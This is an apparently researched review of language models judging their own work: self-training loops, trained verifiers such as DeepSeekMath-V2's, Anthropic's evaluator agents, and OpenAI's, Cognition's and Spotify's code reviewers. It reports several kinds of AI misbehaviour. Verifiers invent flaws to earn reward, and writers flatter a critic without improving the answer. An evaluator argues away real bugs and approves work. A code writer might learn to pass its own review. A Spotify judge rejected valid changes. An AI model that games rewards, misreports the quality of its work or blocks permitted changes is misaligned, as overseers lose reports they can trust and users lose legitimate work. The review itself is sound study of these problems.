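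Before training, the 4B model rejected nearly half of the correct answers. A rejected correct answer can't serve as a good example, and the loop may train the model to avoid it. Pairing the accepted and rejected answers in this test at random gives a rough idea of the harm. In 30% of pairs the model would learn to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, in 20% it would learn the reverse, and in the rest both answers would be right or both wrong. The useful pairs outnumber the harmful ones, which explains how a judge that is right only 55% of the time can still improve the writer. For the 1B model, 26% of pairs would be useful and 24% harmful, and its accuracy on the puzzles rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%.

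The better judge didn't lead to faster progress. The 4B model gained 9.7 points in its first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Perfect verdicts in the second round would have raised accuracy by 12.5 points. The first round may have removed most of the errors that the model could detect.

The shortfall nearly disappeared when Gemma 3 12B revised its answers in response to its own criticism and trained on pairs of rejected originals and accepted revisions. Its score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on perfect verdicts. However, the run with perfect verdicts included no revision, so the 12B model may have nearly caught up because revision gave it better answers to learn from, rather than because it judged well. In a single round of revision, the 4B model corrected 27 of 41 wrong answers but also made 12 of 59 right answers wrong.

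A better judging prompt might have reduced the shortfall too. Gemma 3 27B's verdicts on these puzzles were right between 68% and 90% of the time, depending on which of four prompts was used. The prompt written specifically for the puzzles did worst for both the 27B and the 4B model.

### Training a judge with answer keys

An answer key can supply the missing information while the model still practises on its own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* did this with three small Qwen2.5 models. Each model solved maths problems, and a program labelled the solutions by comparing their final answers with the key. The model then judged these solutions and received a reward for each correct verdict but none for solving a problem. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions in every batch so that the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

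For comparison, they trained the same models to solve the problems, using the same answer key. The table shows how often each model correctly judged another model's solutions and its average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
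| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The paper's conclusion that learning to solve doesn't improve judging holds for the two smaller models, but for the 7B model, training to solve improved judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to judge did (5.0). We can't tell from three small models whether larger ones would follow the same pattern.

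Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, but neither kind of training may have helped much. On the MATH500 problem set, the 7B model scored 74.7% after training to judge and 70.9% after training to solve. Qi and colleagues measured 73.5% for the same model with neither kind of training, although their prompts and settings may have differed. The 7B model's solutions were about a quarter as long after training to judge as after training to solve. Shorter solutions save computation, but they may be why the model scored only 11.7% on the hard 2025 AIME competition after training to judge, compared with 18.1% after training to solve.

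The researchers also combined the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers with a majority vote over 32 samples. Before the model was trained to judge answers, its verdicts added at most 0.2 points to the vote's accuracy on any of four problem sets, and on one set they lowered it by 3.6. After training, they added 1.2 points on MATH500, 1.4 on olympiad problems, and one correct answer out of 30 on the 2025 AIME, but made no difference on the remaining set. Fine-tuning on correctness labels therefore seems to have made the verdicts slightly useful for choosing among answers, at least for a very small model.

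### Proofs scored by experts

Proofs can't be graded against an answer key, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese developer DeepSeek started by having mathematicians score machine-written proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 1 (complete and rigorous). They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's flaws and then scores it. The reward was one minus the absolute difference between the verifier's score and the mathematician's.

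A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reports. The researchers therefore also had experts rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. Including the meta-verifier's rating in the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of the scores. The researchers measured this improvement with the same meta-verifier, so they may have overestimated it.

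The verifier then provided rewards for training a proof writer. When simply prompted to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, the writer tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers changed this by rewarding accurate self-evaluation:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis.

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the model that wrote it gets no reward for scoring it 1, but gets 0.24 for scoring it 0 and explaining the flaw properly. A correct proof with an accurate evaluation gets 1, so the reward is higher for fixing a flaw than for only admitting it.

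As the writer improved, the flaws in its proofs became harder to find. A verifier trained on earlier proofs would have missed more of them, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. In the last two rounds, they replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. A proof got a low score if enough analyses found a confirmed flaw, and a 1 if none did. They say these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But a flawed proof also gets a 1 if every analysis misses the flaw, which would train the verifier to accept such proofs.

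For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded its highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are strong evidence that a model can select and improve its own proofs after suitable training. They don't show how much the judge training added, because no prompted judge chose from the same proofs for comparison.

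### Keeping the judge up to date

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acts as a critic of its own answers during reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing, where a program can't check the result. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, Moonshot first fine-tuned the critic on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data. The critic then ranks answers by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics, including some annotated by people. Moonshot keeps updating the critic on tasks that do have checkable answers, according to Kimi, the company's product site.

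DigitalOcean lists two of the rubric rules. One forbids opening an answer with praise, and the other forbids justifying the answer. Both seem meant to keep the writer from getting a better judgement from the critic without improving the answer.

*Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes the updates as grounding the critic's subjective judgments in objective results. This assumes that practice on maths and code makes a model a better judge of essays. It might, but Zubiaga and colleagues found that training a judge on one kind of data can make it worse on another. K2's overall benchmark scores can't settle the question, because the self-judge was only one part of its training.

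Moonshot's updates also address the risk that the judge falls behind the writer. In a training loop, a judge that still accepts outdated facts, as Davidson and colleagues' models did, could reward an old answer whenever the writer produced it again.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside the agent it advises and uses a separate reward model to reward both. The paper acknowledges that if this model is biased, the critic may learn to satisfy it instead of finding real problems, and the agent may pick up the same bias. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) develops the rubrics together with the agent. Its prompt tells the judge not to guess whether the agent succeeded and to quote the step that broke a rule. A judge that assumes success might overlook bad steps.

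*Reward Engine* (2026) instead keeps the judge fixed while it is in use. The researchers first test the reward on counterexamples, and they accept a repair only if the repaired reward still handles the earlier cases correctly. A fixed judge's scoring can't become steadily more generous, as it did in the meta-rewarding loop, but because the judge doesn't change, the writing model can learn to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

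*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several other methods that train the rubric writer together with the model or the judge. It notes that a medical version still depends on people, because medical records, conversations and rubric standards determine what the evaluator learns to score highly.

### What remains without outside information

All of these loops drew on some information from outside the model:

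| Loop | Outside information | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Human-written answers, human rankings, and Claude 2 to decide when to stop training | GPT-4 and the authors |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Judging examples based on human rankings | Mainly GPT-4 |
| *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* | An answer key for every training problem | Answer keys |
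| Shao and colleagues | Expert scores for proofs and for analyses of proofs | Mathematicians and the trained verifier |
| Kimi K2 | Preference data, rubrics annotated by people, and checkable tasks | No separate test of the self-judge |
| Qi and colleagues, self-judged | No labels for the training answers | Known solutions |

Qi and colleagues' loop is the closest to pure self-training, but it started from models that developers had already trained as assistants. The researchers also compared several cut-offs for accepting an answer, and the 44.8% on the puzzles is the best of four results, the lowest of which was 40.1%.

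None of the loops in the table used a formal proof checker. Qi and colleagues also tested models from an earlier project, Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming tasks and a computer runs the code to check its answers. These models did worse than Qi and colleagues' own on hard maths problems, but most of the difference could be because Absolute Zero began with models that had no training as assistants.

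Outside the puzzles, the gains from self-judged training were small. Qi and colleagues ran one round of training on 20,000 examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on word problems with tables, but lost 0.2 on grade-school maths. Qwen2.5 7B gained between 0.4 and 2.5 points on the same kinds of problems. Doubling the data to 40,000 examples brought Gemma little or no further improvement.

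Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably judge open-ended solutions, and their test doesn't rule this out. Gemma's verdicts on competition maths were right 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the prompt, but the model solves about 76% of MATH500 problems, so accepting every answer might have been almost as accurate.

The loop also barely extended the range of problems the model could solve. After three rounds on the puzzles, Gemma's accuracy on a single attempt had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer among 32 samples had only gone from 78.0% to 78.8%. Lucky guesses inflate both shares, since a puzzle with five people has only 32 possible answers. The pattern was the same on MATH500, where guessing is much harder. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while the share solved within 32 samples went from 93.8% to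 94.0%. The sharpening account predicts this result, which means that even a perfect choice among 32 samples would be hardly more accurate after the loop than before it.

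## Reports from systems in use

Several companies have built products in which a model judges its own work, and have described the results. Their reports cover longer and messier tasks than most experiments do, such as building a whole application, and the models were current at the time. The reports are also harder to interpret, because most of the companies were describing their own products and they usually changed the prompt, context and tools together, and sometimes the training too.

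### A separate evaluating agent

In an engineering post of March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described having Claude design web pages and build applications over several hours without supervision. When agents evaluated what they had just made, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would find it mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a layout looks generic. The post doesn't compare these evaluations with the agents' evaluations of equally mediocre work by others, as controlled tests of self-preference would, so the agents may have been lenient towards all work.

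To counter this leniency, Rajasekaran had one agent, the generator, build the page and another, the evaluator, judge it. Both were Claude, but the evaluator had its own instructions and context. The evaluator was still lenient, but prompting it to be sceptical worked much better than trying to make the generator critical of its own work.

The evaluator scored each page for coherence, originality, technical execution and ease of use. Coherence and originality counted most because Claude already did well on the other two, and the criteria penalised clichés such as purple gradients over white cards. Rajasekaran added examples with detailed scores to bring the evaluator's judgements closer to a person's. The evaluator used the live page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the page and wrote a critique. The generator then refined the design or started again in another style. This cycle ran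 for 5 to 15 rounds.

Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The post doesn't report whether the evaluator had scored those middle versions highest, which would have directly tested self-selection. The generator had also received the criteria, and its first pages were already better than pages made without them. Some of the improvement therefore came from better instructions rather than from evaluation, as in the writing task that Huang, Chen and colleagues re-examined.

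For applications, a third agent first expanded a short request into a full specification. The generator and evaluator then agreed on criteria for each stage of the build, including 27 for one stage of a program for making video games. The evaluator clicked through the running program and scored it, and the stage failed if any score fell below a set threshold.

The evaluator did this badly at first. It would find a real problem, argue that it was minor and approve the work, and it rarely tested unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. The grading became reasonable after several rounds of this. This added one person's judgments to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

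With Claude Opus 4.5, a single agent built a game maker whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system built one whose game Rajasekaran could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison used only one request, and the specification had grown to 16 features, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator. The evaluator also missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

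When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished building. The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button captured no sound. It was less help with the music itself because Claude can't hear.

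These results look better than those of Huang, Chen and colleagues, whose models usually lost accuracy after reviewing their answers. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The evaluator could also run the program, which gave it information that a model can't get by only rereading its answer.

### Rubrics that demand evidence

Anthropic now sells a similar loop, called Outcomes, in which the customer supplies a rubric and a grader checks each draft against it. The grader has the same model and tools as the writer but can't see the writer's reasoning. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) warn in *Outcomes*, a guide for developers, that by default the grader tends to approve everything. If the rubric requires only that a report cover electricity charges, the grader can pass it after finding a paragraph on the subject, whereas a rubric that requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt means the grader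 has to find that figure. In the rating studies, narrow questions also produced some of the best agreement between models' ratings and people's.

In their example, an agent wrote a brief on the economics of charging electric cars. The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for electricity charges and cited a news article for a company's losses, although the rubric required an official filing. It rejected the second because the new source was a press release attached to a filing. It approved the third after checking that all six sources were online and contained the quoted words.

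The approved brief still seems to have broken the rubric, which asked for the company's most recent annual or quarterly report. The brief gave the loss for 2024, but the run was in May 2026, when the results for 2025 should have been available. The grader checked the type of document carefully but apparently overlooked the date.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, and by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for slides. An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, credited the whole platform with a gain of "up to 10 points", so it is unclear how much the Outcomes grader contributed. Neither announcement gives the number of tasks or explains who judged success.

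### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. The same model writes code and reviews it, with different instructions for each task. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code.

Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code, and OpenAI's 2024 code critic was built for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, so it can check how a change affects other parts of the program. When the researchers gave GPT-5 these abilities without review training, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved the results further.

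Experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to open-source projects, and OpenAI found that the trained model's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than GPT-5's. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that it was right. The ratings are therefore noisy. The trained model had also received general coding training that GPT-5 lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to review.

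The researchers deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and the trust lost through a false alarm is equivalent to another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. When training the model that writes the code, OpenAI prefers checks that catch as many errors as possible, since false alarms don't take up a developer's time there. Instructions can also change what the reviewer reports, from only certain and critical bugs to everything.

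The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The model may be worse at judging its own code, or Codex's code may have contained fewer real bugs, so that more of the comments were false alarms. The figures don't show how many bugs were in the 64% of pull requests that got no comment.

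A second test measured how many known bugs the reviewer found with different amounts of reasoning. The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its share fell faster for Codex's code when the researchers cut its reasoning budget. This fits the experiments in which models struggled to see their own errors, although the two sets of bugs may not have been equally hard. An earlier review model had found all of these bugs, so the test leaves out any that both models would miss.

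More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive, and across all pull requests they acted on 52.7% of comments. Augment Code, which sells a competing tool, reports that developers acted on a similar share of human reviewers' comments (50%) and on 45% of its agent's. But a developer can ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one, so these rates measure usefulness better than accuracy. Trębacz also warned that some developers had begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe, and that a model which both writes and reviews code might learn to write code that passes its own review. OpenAI has not seen clear signs of the second problem, but it has no direct way to measure it.

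### Other reviewers of machine-written code

Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the AI reviewer at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coding agent. Yan argues that this is because models reason less well over long contexts and because a reviewer without the user's instructions is freer to question them. The coding agent, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which of the reported bugs to fix. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context and doesn't say how many of the bugs people confirmed.

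In Anthropic's code review tool, several agents look for bugs and then check one another's findings. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. An engineer who ignores a finding may not bother to mark it as incorrect, so this figure doesn't mean that the tool is far more accurate than OpenAI's.

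Spotify had a less favourable experience with a prompted judge, which it later removed. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes how the judge compared each finished change with the original request, after automatic tests had passed. The judge rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, most often because the coding agent had done more than it was asked. The agent fixed the problem in half of the rejected sessions. Spotify presented the judge as a useful safeguard but had not yet evaluated it. By the following March, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), the company's engineers said that the judge had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes. They had removed it as models improved, and found that automatic builds and tests, with checking steps in the agent's own prompt, were enough. An unknown number of the rejections were therefore mistakes, so the rejection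 rate alone does not show that the judge worked well.

### Proofs that experts checked

Systems that write mathematical proofs provide better evidence about accuracy, because mathematicians have graded what the model approved. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini writes a solution, checks it in a separate step and revises it. They found that when the model checked a solution without access to its original reasoning, it identified flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is, or that training may reward bluffing.

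Aletheia can also decline to answer. It answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and scored more than 82% on the ones it answered. It did better than Gemini's Deep Think mode with the same base model, although the prompts and the revision step also differed.

The results were much worse on open problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), the same group ran Aletheia on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it approved 212 of its own answers. People could grade 200 of these, and 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but based on a misreading of the question, and the remaining 13 solved the intended problem.

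The verifier filtered out most of the failures. Excluding the 12 ungradable answers, Aletheia failed to return a correct solution to 625 problems, and the verifier approved a flawed solution to 22% of them. But Aletheia solved so few problems that these mistakes outnumbered the correct answers by more than two to one.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, had better results with a stricter procedure. They first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls, but the checker often missed subtle flaws even with a fresh context. In the final system, one round of checks covers the problem statement, the citations and the structure of the proof, and a second goes through the argument step by step. The researchers attribute the early failures to the model's bias towards its own reasoning, but in their main result GPT-5.5 also both wrote and checked the proofs. As checker, it accepted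 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances.

The improvement must therefore have come from the procedure, a better model or easier problems, not from using a different model as the judge. With only 17 cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are flawed could still be as high as one in six. An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.
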